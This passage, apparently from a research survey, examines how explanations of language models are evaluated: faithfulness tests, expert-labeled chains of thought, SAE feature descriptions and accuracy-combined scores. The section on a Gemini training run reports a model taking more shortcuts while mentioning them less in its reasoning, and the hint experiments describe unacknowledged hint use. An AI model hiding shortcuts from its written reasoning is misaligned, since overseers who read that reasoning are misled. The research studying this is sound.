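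ConSim replaces the category names with labels such as "Class_0" to keep the simulator from solving the task directly. The simulator must work out what each label means from the examples and explanations, so an explanation can score well just by revealing the hidden name. To show this, the researchers invented a method that "explains" a decision for Class_0 with the single word "surgeon". That word contains no information about how the classifier recognizes surgeons, yet the method scored higher than every real method.

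The same could happen with the bank's model if a tester replaced "approved" and "refused" with A and B. The explanation "A means refused" alone would greatly improve a simulator's predictions, and the postcode explanation might score lower because it doesn't include what each letter means. Hiding the names in the explanations too would not be enough, since phrases like "turned down" or "medical specialist who operates" would still reveal them.

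The researchers recommend several precautions:

- Include many cases that the model got wrong, since solving the task correctly won't predict these.
- Test an empty explanation that only reveals the label, and distrust any ranking in which it does well.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of the gains as well as their statistical significance.
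- Choose new or difficult tasks that simulators can't easily solve from what they already know.

Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. The results of Karvonen and colleagues suggest that stronger simulators might also need explanations less. Mayne and colleagues also compare each explanation with another model's account of the same answer. Without that comparison, a positive gain shows that an explanation helps prediction, but not that it contains anything only the model that gave the answer could have revealed.

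## Do the faithfulness tests themselves work?

Different faithfulness tests can give very different results for the same explanations, and it is hard to tell which is right. Researchers can check a test only on explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, which requires knowing the model's real reasons, and those are what the test is supposed to reveal. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by planting a reason in a model or by asking experts to label a model's reasoning by hand.

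### Planting a reason

Zaman and Srivastava edit pairs of models so that both models in a pair should give the same answer for different reasons. In one pair, one model treats the singer Rihanna as a lawyer and the other treats her as a researcher. Both should give the same answer when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation that she is a researcher is faithful only to the second model.

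In this framework, called Causal Diagnosticity, the researchers choose one copy, run a faithfulness test on both explanations and see which gets the higher score. Over n pairs, the test's diagnosticity is

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

where d is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0 if the unfaithful one does, and 0.5 if they tie. A test that is right on six of ten pairs, wrong on two and tied on two has a diagnosticity of 0.7. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and so does a test that always ties.

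There are four tasks:

- **Fact-checking:** yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy:** "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" one of two countries. One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals. The other has a different capital for France, but can still use the fact that Paris is a French city.
- **Counting:** how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two for a copy that treats countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.
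- **Several steps:** whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood, who has seven. One copy gives Baldwin three children and the other gives him four.

The table shows diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B first, then Gemma 2 9B. The first four tests alter the reasoning and measure how much the probability of the original answer changes.

| Test | Fact-checking | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
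| Filler tokens (dots replace the reasoning) | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Truncation | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Added mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

The filler-token test did best overall and was the only one significantly above chance on every task with both models. Many of the other results are close to 0.5, and some are below it. The table leaves out the analogies because the edits often failed on them. The edited model should give a faithful explanation a higher probability than an unfaithful one, but it did so for fewer than half of the analogy pairs. Zaman and Srivastava call the analogy results unreliable.

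Simulatability probably scores 0.50 because of ties. The simulator had to predict the answer that the explanation was about, and both explanations in a pair support that answer. The result is only weak evidence about simulators that predict answers to related questions.

Ties also help explain why continuous scores usually did better than yes-or-no scores. If the dots change the model's answer for both explanations, or for neither, a yes-or-no test gives them the same score. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler-token test had a diagnosticity of 0.50 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.83 when it used the change in probability. For paraphrasing, however, the continuous version had lower diagnosticity on three of the four tasks.

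### How realistic is a planted reason?

In the main experiments, the researchers left the network unchanged and made the edit with a sentence in the prompt, which told the model to accept a new fact and use it. They also wrote the explanations themselves, so that each one would mention the planted fact.

This may have made the filler-token test's task easier than it would normally be. The test's score is

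P(answer, given the explanation) − P(answer, given the dots)

In one variant, a single group of dots replaces the whole explanation. The second term is then the same for both explanations, so the test ranks the faithful one higher whenever it makes the model more confident in its answer than the unfaithful one does. If the prompt says Rihanna is a researcher, the model may well lose confidence when the explanation calls her a lawyer. The test would then succeed by detecting a contradiction between the explanation and the prompt. This variant did better than the original on three of the four tasks, but when a bank wants to know why its model refused a loan, the prompt has no comparable sentence for an explanation to contradict.

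Further experiments by Zaman and Srivastava give more reason for doubt. When they edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the filler-token test fell to 0.50, which is chance, on both fact-checking and counting. Many of the weight edits failed on fact-checking, which could explain the score on that task. But on counting, the weight edits worked better than the prompt edits. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the test scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks, though some of those explanations didn't reflect the planted fact, so the difference between the faithful and unfaithful explanation in each pair was less clear.

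Truncating an explanation can also leave broken text, which may itself change the model's answer. In one example, the prompt includes the false claim that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, and the explanation repeats it. When the test cut the explanation to "Satchel Paige profess", the probability of the correct answer, "No", fell from 0.96 to 0.05. The claim about hurling was still in the prompt, so the model may have been reacting to the broken text rather than to missing information.

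Even a successful edit inserts only a single, one-sentence fact. The bank's model may combine dozens of small influences, some of which have no obvious name. A test that can distinguish "lawyer" from "researcher" might still miss an influence like the postcode, which changes the decision without supplying a reason anyone would state. The method also can't check tests that need a new explanation for each changed input, such as the insertion test, or tests that give one score to a whole dataset, such as the correlation between influence and mention.

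### Expert labels

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought instead of editing models. The chains came from four models answering questions about logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. The experts marked a chain as unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, or if its steps did not really lead to the answer. Skipped steps were the most common sign, followed by selective explanation.

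The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81 to 0.97, after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't settle. They had no access to the models' reasoning beyond the text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and use visible signs as a practical substitute, but a smooth, false explanation may show none of these signs. The labels are therefore open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that human judgements of an explanation measure plausibility.

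Despite that limitation, the labels can still show which methods agree with a careful reader. Shen and colleagues compared nine methods and two simple baselines using F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged chains that the experts labeled unfaithful) with recall (the share of chains labeled unfaithful that the method flagged). For Llama 3.1 on the logic questions, random guessing scored 35.4 out of 100, added mistakes 47.9, truncation 48.6, and the better of two LLM judges 77.7. The same judge did worse on Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring 54.7 on logic and 41.6 on mathematics.

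The judges lead partly because the comparison favors them. They read the same text as the experts and can look for the same skipped steps, whereas truncation measures whether the answer depends on the text. A low F1 for truncation could mean that the test is poor, that the labels are poor, or that the test and labels measure different things.

### Right answers and wrong answers

The experts labeled 23% of the chains with correct answers as unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. A method could therefore seem to detect unfaithfulness when it is only detecting wrong answers. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined this possibility using a later release of the labels. They report AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, where 0.5 is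 again chance.

Simply flagging every wrong answer gave an AUROC of 0.70, and none of the metrics beat it. Only an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, did better, at 0.78. The researchers then looked at right and wrong answers separately, so that a method could no longer gain by spotting mistakes:

| Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, as intended | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.67 | 0.53 |
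| Number of steps without support | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| LLM judge | 0.83 | 0.68 |

On wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance, although values up to about 0.6 can't be ruled out. The judge kept some ability but was much less accurate. On correct answers, counting unsupported steps worked largely because unfaithful chains tended to be longer.

Step removal deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. A larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. On correct answers, however, the average change was smaller for chains the experts labeled faithful (0.23) than for those they labeled unfaithful (0.41). Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a justification written around a given answer is more easily disrupted.

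The filler-token test, which also removes reasoning and looks for a change, succeeded on edited models, but it was used for a different comparison. Zaman and Srivastava compared two explanations of the same answer from the same model, so the model's ability to answer without the reasoning affected both scores about equally. Angdembay and colleagues compared chains for different questions, some of which the model could answer easily without help. Tests of this kind may be more useful for choosing between two explanations of one answer than for ranking explanations of different answers.

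The experts may have known which answers were wrong and judged the reasoning more harshly for it. To get labels without human judgement, Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with a hint at the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They labeled a chain unfaithful if the model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Step removal again ranked the chains in the wrong order more often than not, with AUROCs of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. This test is not fully independent, because the faithful chains came from problems the models had solved unaided, where a missing step should matter least.

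### Does improving one score improve the others?

If the tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should raise its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and measured how its scores on all the other tests changed.

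Among the four tests that corrupt the reasoning, when the score on one rose, the score on another also rose in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the other scores had moved at random, about 36 would have risen in each set. The tests are therefore related, but improving the score on one does not guarantee a better score on another.

For Llama 3.1 on the science questions, training on the added-mistakes test roughly doubled that test's score, from 0.097 to 0.191. The filler-token score rose slightly, from 0.155 to 0.163, while the truncation score fell from 0.121 to 0.119. Paraphrasing, which should ideally leave the answer's probability unchanged and so score 0, moved from −0.022 to −0.038. Across all models and both sets of questions, the paraphrasing score got worse in 8 of 12 cases after training on added mistakes. Sun and colleagues think the two tests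 may conflict, because the added-mistakes test rewards a model for reacting to changes in its reasoning, while the paraphrasing test rewards it for staying stable.

Gains carried over more consistently when models were trained on a test that makes them unlearn the content of a reasoning step. Scores on the tests that don't change the model's weights then rose in 24 of 30 cases on science and 23 of 25 on logic. This makes unlearning the safer choice for a developer who can train on only one test, but Sun and colleagues say they measured agreement between the tests, not their validity. Scores on two tests could rise together because the model's answers had come to depend more on its reasoning text, even if that text still left out the main reason for the answer.

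### When training reaches the written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes without making the writing match what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high grade without properly doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

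*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

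In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But anyone who judged this model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts, and only its solutions showed that it was not. A faithfulness test that compares mentions with behavior could detect such a change, unless developers had also trained the model to pass that test.

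### Chance and sensitivity to wording

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. One reason is that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. Another is that models are sensitive to wording. Removing a comma can change a prediction, and adding "Please answer this question" can lower accuracy. If a tester changes a postcode and the decision changes, the cause may therefore be random variation or some trivial feature of the new text.

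They also point out that a model may rely on what it learned in training and still predict a sentiment after every emotional word has been removed from the text. Finally, edited inputs can be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or responds to patterns that ordinary text doesn't contain.

The hint experiment by Angdembay and colleagues shows how serious the problem of chance can be. Llama had answered each problem wrongly once and then correctly after a hint. When the researchers asked again without the hint, Llama solved 59% of these problems, so a second attempt might have been enough for many of them even without the hint.

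A defender of the tests can reply that random variation is a reason to run them more often. Suppose the bank's model refuses a borderline application 70% of the time. Two runs on the same file will then disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. With 50 runs on each version of the file, the number that Matton and colleagues used, the standard error of the difference in refusal rates is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.09. If changing the postcode lowered the refusal rate from 70% to 30%, the effect would be easy to detect.

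Because wording alone can change a model's decision, testers need comparison edits. They can remove commas, change the spacing or rephrase a sentence, and measure how often the decision changes. If these edits change the decision in 5% of cases and a new postcode changes it in 40%, the postcode itself matters. A comma that changes the decision is also a cause, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete, but an applicant would learn more from hearing that her case was borderline.

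The other two objections are weaker against some tests than against others. If removing the words an explanation names doesn't change the answer, that can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, as Herrewijnen and colleagues concede. Testers can avoid unnatural inputs by using pairs of real cases, as Mayne and colleagues did.

More runs and better comparisons reduce random error, but they cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Running step removal a thousand times on every chain with a correct answer would produce very precise scores, but those scores would probably still rank reasoning that the experts considered unfaithful above reasoning they considered faithful about two times in three.

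## How are explanations of a model's internal features scored?

Researchers can measure how strongly an internal feature responds to any text, so they can test a description of the feature against those measurements without a human-written reference. Researchers who check self-explanations don't have this advantage.

The simplest part of a model is a neuron, which computes one number, its activation, for each token the model reads. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to turn a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers. Nearly all of these numbers are zero for any one token. Each position in the list is a feature, and some features respond to one recognizable thing, such as words for women. An autoencoder can have millions of features, so a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and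 describes what they have in common. Another language model usually scores the description on new passages.

### Predicting the activations

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring. A language model reads a feature's description and a passage, then predicts the feature's activation on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. This resembles simulatability, but the simulator predicts the explained model's internal activations instead of its answer.

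According to OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed scores that need less compute and test whether a description can separate passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description.

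### Using the description as a search query

Embedding scoring needs no language model to judge the passages. An encoder turns the description and each passage into vectors, and a program ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the description. Suppose the description is "words about going back or returning". Here are six passages with invented cosines:

| Passage | Feature active? | Cosine |
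|---|---|---|
| "They drove back to the farm" | Yes | 0.66 |
| "The army withdrew overnight" | Yes | 0.58 |
| "He owes me a return call" | Yes | 0.41 |
| "She walked to the station" | No | 0.47 |
| "Snacks and frozen pizza" | No | 0.25 |
| "The baritone sang well" | No | 0.22 |

There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pair an activating passage with a non-activating one. The activating passage has the higher cosine similarity in eight of them, so the score is 8/9 ≈ 0.89. In the ninth, the return call ranks below the walk to the station. The score is an AUROC, so chance level is 0.5.

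Only the order of the cosines matters, so adding 0.3 to all of them would not change the score. A high baseline similarity shared by every text therefore has no effect, but a baseline that varies between texts could change the order. Unlike similarity to a human reference, the score also depends on the network being explained, because that network determines which passages count as activating.

Paulo and colleagues compared the methods on 800 descriptions of features in Gemma 2 9B. They also had people rate 81 descriptions against passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the active tokens). The costs are estimates for 100 passages per feature, using Llama 70B for the first three methods.

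| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with embedding score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 or more | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | | 0.32 |

Embedding scores agree fairly well with scores from detection, which also evaluates whole passages, but much less with scores from fuzzing and simulation, which evaluate single tokens. On the human rating scale, only descriptions that fit the active tokens could get the top score, which probably favored fuzzing and simulation.

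One feature in the study responded to words like "plus", and its description mentioned logical operators and conjunctions. The description's simulation score was 0.73, because the simulator correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about the cost of installing a unit. Its embedding score was 0.43, worse than chance, because the sentence's embedding has little in common with that of a description about grammar. Features that respond to capital letters or to the first word of a sentence would probably cause the same problem.

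The opposite happened with a feature whose description mentioned words for movement and progression. Its embedding score was 0.74 because most of the activating passages mentioned motion, but its simulation score was 0.04 because the simulator predicted activation on the wrong words. An encoder with 7 billion parameters did not score descriptions significantly better than the one with 400 million. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to quickly find bad descriptions for researchers to refine.

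### Descriptions that are too broad

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

Suppose the feature is active in 10 of 10,000 passages, and "stop" occurs in those 10 and in 90 others. A scorer that follows the broad description picks 100 passages and is wrong about 90 of them. The correlation between its picks and the feature's real activity is 0.31, but the AUROC is above 0.99 because 90 errors are a tiny share of the 9,990 inactive passages. Embedding scoring uses AUROC, so it can give an overly broad description a high score. Simulation can too when researchers save money by testing only the most active passages and a few random ones, since the random ones will seldom contain "stop".

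In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether scores fall when a neuron's description is too broad, using image and language models. They made correct descriptions too broad by marking extra, randomly chosen inputs as matching, which should lower any sound score. Correlation over ordinary inputs fell for 99.9% of the neurons, but AUROC fell for only 59%, and correlation over top-activating and random inputs fell for only 60%.

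They also used neurons with known meanings, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Ordinary correlation scored 0.88, AUROC 0.77, and correlation over top and random inputs 0.66.

In another kind of test, a language model writes text that fits the description, and the researcher checks whether the text activates the feature. This test has the opposite bias. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that a description that is slightly too narrow still scores well, because all the text written to fit it activates the feature. A researcher who uses both kinds of test can catch descriptions that are too broad as well as ones that are too narrow.

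Even an accurate description may fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 features that experts had labeled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone described 101 features, so that label can't identify which of them a model relied on. McCann proposes showing a judge one passage that activates only the feature in question and one that activates only a similar feature. If the description fits both equally well, the judge will do no better than chance at telling them apart. This would cost about 32 times as much as detection, and McCann has not yet tried it with a language model as the judge. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) already uses a simpler version, adding up to 50 passages per feature in which that feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

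### Features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a high score shows that a network has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

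For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smaller models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice. Scores then fell to near chance.

The control suggests why random networks score well. They still receive consistent vectors for the same word, so a feature can respond to "bank" wherever it occurs, and "the word bank" is then an accurate description. To check how simple the features were, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

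H = −Σ p(t) × log p(t)

Here p(t) is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its most activating passages. H is 0 if the feature responds to only one token. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random models, H was generally lower and did not show this rise.

Descriptions of a random network's features can therefore be true. A high score is evidence that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that training produced the feature or that the network uses it for anything complex. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones and measuring how abstract the features are.

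Partly random autoencoders can score almost as well as fully trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of an autoencoder's components at or near random values and trained the rest. The resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. A completely untrained autoencoder did much worse in the study by Paulo and colleagues, with a median fuzzing accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained one and 0.51 for random descriptions.

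Korznikov and colleagues also planted 3,200 known features in artificial data. In the more realistic version, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted features, and the fourth recovered 43%. An explanation can therefore describe an autoencoder's feature accurately even if that feature is not one of those used to build the data.

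### How much of the score comes from the description?

A scorer might also do well without using the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in each non-activating passage and 1.9 in each activating one. A rule based only on the number of marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. This rule required knowing how many marks the non-activating passages had. A version without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

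The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen removed the difference in marks and retested one of them, its average score did not change, and Chen did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can score higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule alongside every score and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions. In one simulation test on passages cut at random points, the correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so that score did depend on the description.

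Scores also depend on the choice of passages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the text, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. With simulation on a small Pythia model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Under both simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten highest-scoring in another.

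Fuzzing, which agreed best with human ratings in the earlier study, was the least reliable method here. When only the wording of the descriptions changed, stable differences between features accounted for about a quarter of the variance in fuzzing scores, compared with 82 to 93% for detection. Van der Ben and colleagues also measured how similar the descriptions were to one another, using cosine similarity and BERTScore. Both measures stayed high even when the descriptions' scores varied substantially, so similar descriptions can receive different scores.

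### Changing the feature

All of these methods test what activates a feature, not how it affects the model's output, and the two can differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to text about business competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. It seems to contribute to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The description "competitive business" could get a high detection score, but it would not help anyone predict the effect of amplifying the feature.

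To test whether a description matched a feature's effect on the model's output, researchers in one study amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two other features. A judge read the description and chose which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 features, descriptions based on activating passages led to the right choice 49% of the time. Descriptions based on the words the feature promotes or suppresses most strongly did better, at 57%, but were worse at predicting what activates the feature. Descriptions that combined both kinds of information generally did best on both tests.

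Earlier evidence from neurons was even less favorable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. Paulo and colleagues also found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and a score based on interventions. A feature's layer may partly explain this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that features closely tied to their inputs are typically found in early layers, while features with clear effects on the output appear in later ones.

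Interventions must also be comparably strong for every feature. If a tester amplifies a feature enough, the model may just repeat one word, which is easy to describe but is little evidence of the feature's normal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

When researchers know the correct description of a feature in advance, they can compare a generated explanation with it directly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, includes semantic similarity to an expected concept among its measures. This comparison is most reliable when the feature's meaning is built in, as in *FIND* (2023), a benchmark of functions whose structure its designers know. Experts' descriptions of real networks are a less reliable reference. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns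 that they can be incomplete or subjective, and that a language model may have memorized them from published work.

In the loan example, engineers might find a feature that is active on every postcode and on nothing else. "Postcodes" would be an accurate description, but the feature might have no effect on the decision. To find out, they would have to suppress it and run the woman's application again. If the model still rejected the application, another part of the network might carry the same information, so they would also need to test features together.

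## How are explanation scores combined with accuracy?

Most of the scores covered so far do not depend on whether the model's answer is right. If the woman in the loan example would have repaid the loan, refusing her was a mistake, but the paraphrase, which gives her debts as the reason, is still a fluent and sensible explanation. It could even make the mistake harder to spot, since Cai and colleagues found that LLM judges rejected fewer wrong answers when each came with a specific justification.

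An answer can also be right when the explanation is wrong. In *PROSLEX*, Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had language models read the facts of Indian court cases, name the sections of the criminal code that applied, and give reasons. In one case, GPT-4 correctly chose the section on rioting, but as its reason it cited a passage about a scuffle outside a hospital, which does not amount to a riot. Legal experts had marked a different passage, in which the accused allegedly came with a group, assaulted the chief medical officer and threatened other staff.

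### Scoring explanations only where the answer is right

One solution is to leave out wrong answers, as *e-ViL*, the study of explanations about images, does in its human ratings. The researchers shuffled each test set once and took the first 300 questions that each model answered correctly, so the samples overlap but are not the same. On VCR, the hardest of the three datasets, the best model answered 69.8% of the questions correctly and the worst 39.0%. The best model needed about 430 questions to reach 300 correct answers, and the worst needed about 770. The worst model got only about 170 of the first 430 right, so the two samples share at most about 170 questions.

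Averaging explanation scores over only the questions a model answers correctly can make a weak model look good. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and two models write equally good explanations, which score 0.8 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. One model answers only the easy questions correctly, so its explanations average 0.8. The other answers every question correctly and averages 0.65. The better model gets the lower explanation score because its average includes the hard questions.

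Researchers could instead compare models only on questions that all of them got right. *e-ViL* rejects this because a later model might get some of those questions wrong, and because the comparison would favor questions the weakest model can answer.

### Multiplying the two scores

They combine the two scores by multiplication:

overall score = task accuracy × average explanation score on correct answers

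This is the same as averaging over all questions, with explanations of wrong answers scored 0. In the example with easy and hard questions, the weaker model gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the better one gets 1 × 0.65 = 0.65, so the better model ranks higher.

If raters mark each explanation as correct or incorrect, the product of accuracy and the explanation score is the share of all questions on which both the answer and the explanation are correct. For the two small networks that Camburu and colleagues trained on e-SNLI, this share is 0.84 × 0.35 ≈ 29% when the network answered first and 0.82 × 0.64 ≈ 52% when it explained first. The network that explained first had a much higher combined score, although it was two points less accurate.

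However, multiplying accuracy by the average explanation score hides which of the two is low. Suppose two banks each use a model to decide 1,000 loan applications. The first model decides 900 correctly, and its explanations of those decisions average 0.5. The second decides 500 correctly, and its explanations of those decisions average 0.9. Both models have an overall score of 0.45, even though the first makes 100 wrong decisions and the second makes 500. If half of the applications deserve approval, the second model is no more accurate than tossing a coin.

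The results of *e-ViL* on e-SNLI-VE include a milder case:

| Model | Accuracy | Explanation score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 79.5 | 68.9 | 54.8 |
| FME | 73.7 | 58.5 | 43.1 |
| RVT | 72.0 | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| PJ-X | 69.2 | 59.6 | 41.2 |

FME and RVT almost tie, one with slightly better answers and the other with slightly better explanations. Ranking the last three models by explanation score reverses their overall order. Their explanation scores differ by only about one point, which is probably noise with 300 explanations per model, so accuracy determines the ranking.

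When two scores are multiplied, the one that varies more generally has more influence on the product. On VCR, the overall scores of the best and worst models were 45.5 and 20.6. Giving the worst model the best one's accuracy would raise its overall score to 36.8, while giving it the best one's explanation score would raise it only to 25.4. Accuracy would have even more influence if it were multiplied by raw BERTScores, which hardly differed among the systems that Yuan and colleagues tested on e-SNLI. The resulting ranking would mostly match the ranking by accuracy.

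The researchers give every explanation of a wrong answer a score of 0, which they call a simplified assumption. This is reasonable for measuring whether an explanation justifies the right answer, but not for measuring faithfulness. If refusing the woman was a mistake, the postcode explanation and the paraphrase would both get 0, even though the postcode explanation would lead the bank's engineers straight to the fault. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

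### Separate columns for court cases

Researchers can avoid choosing a formula by reporting accuracy and explanation quality side by side. *NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* (2024) does this for Indian court judgments. It introduces NyayaAnumana, a dataset of 702,945 cases, and INLegalLlama, a version of Llama 2 that predicts whether a court will accept an appeal and explains why. The researchers trained Llama 2 further on court documents, then on PredEx, an earlier collection of Indian cases with explanations by legal experts.

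The table gives their results on PredEx. Accuracy is measured on 3,044 test cases split evenly between the two outcomes, so guessing would be right half the time. The other columns use 50 of these cases. Experts rated each explanation from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (better than the expert's own).

| Model | Accuracy | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLegalLlama | 76.1% | 43.8 | 68.3 | 3.54 |
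| Llama 2, trained on court documents only | 50.9% | 22.9 | 58.3 | 3.26 |
| Llama 2 | 57.3% | 21.1 | 61.9 | 3.06 |
| Llama 2, trained on PredEx only | 51.8% | 44.0 | 69.1 | 2.84 |
| Aalap, another Indian legal model | not given | 17.0 | 55.4 | 2.46 |
| Gemini Pro | 58.1% | 25.9 | 63.3 | 2.24 |

Llama 2 trained only on PredEx had the highest ROUGE-L and BERTScore of the six models, but it ranked fourth in the expert ratings and predicted outcomes hardly better than chance. Gemini Pro ranked third on both metrics but last in the expert ratings. Across all the models, the rank correlation with the expert ratings is only 0.14 for BERTScore and 0.20 for ROUGE-L.

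The two models with the highest similarity scores were the two trained on PredEx explanations, so they had probably picked up the experts' phrasing. Training Llama 2 on PredEx alone raised its BERTScore by 7.2 points, but its accuracy fell by 5.5 points and its expert rating by 0.22. Training it on court documents alone lowered its BERTScore by 3.6 points and raised its expert rating by 0.20. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, chance could easily produce rating differences of 0.2 with 50 cases, but not the gap of 1.3 between INLegalLlama and Gemini Pro.

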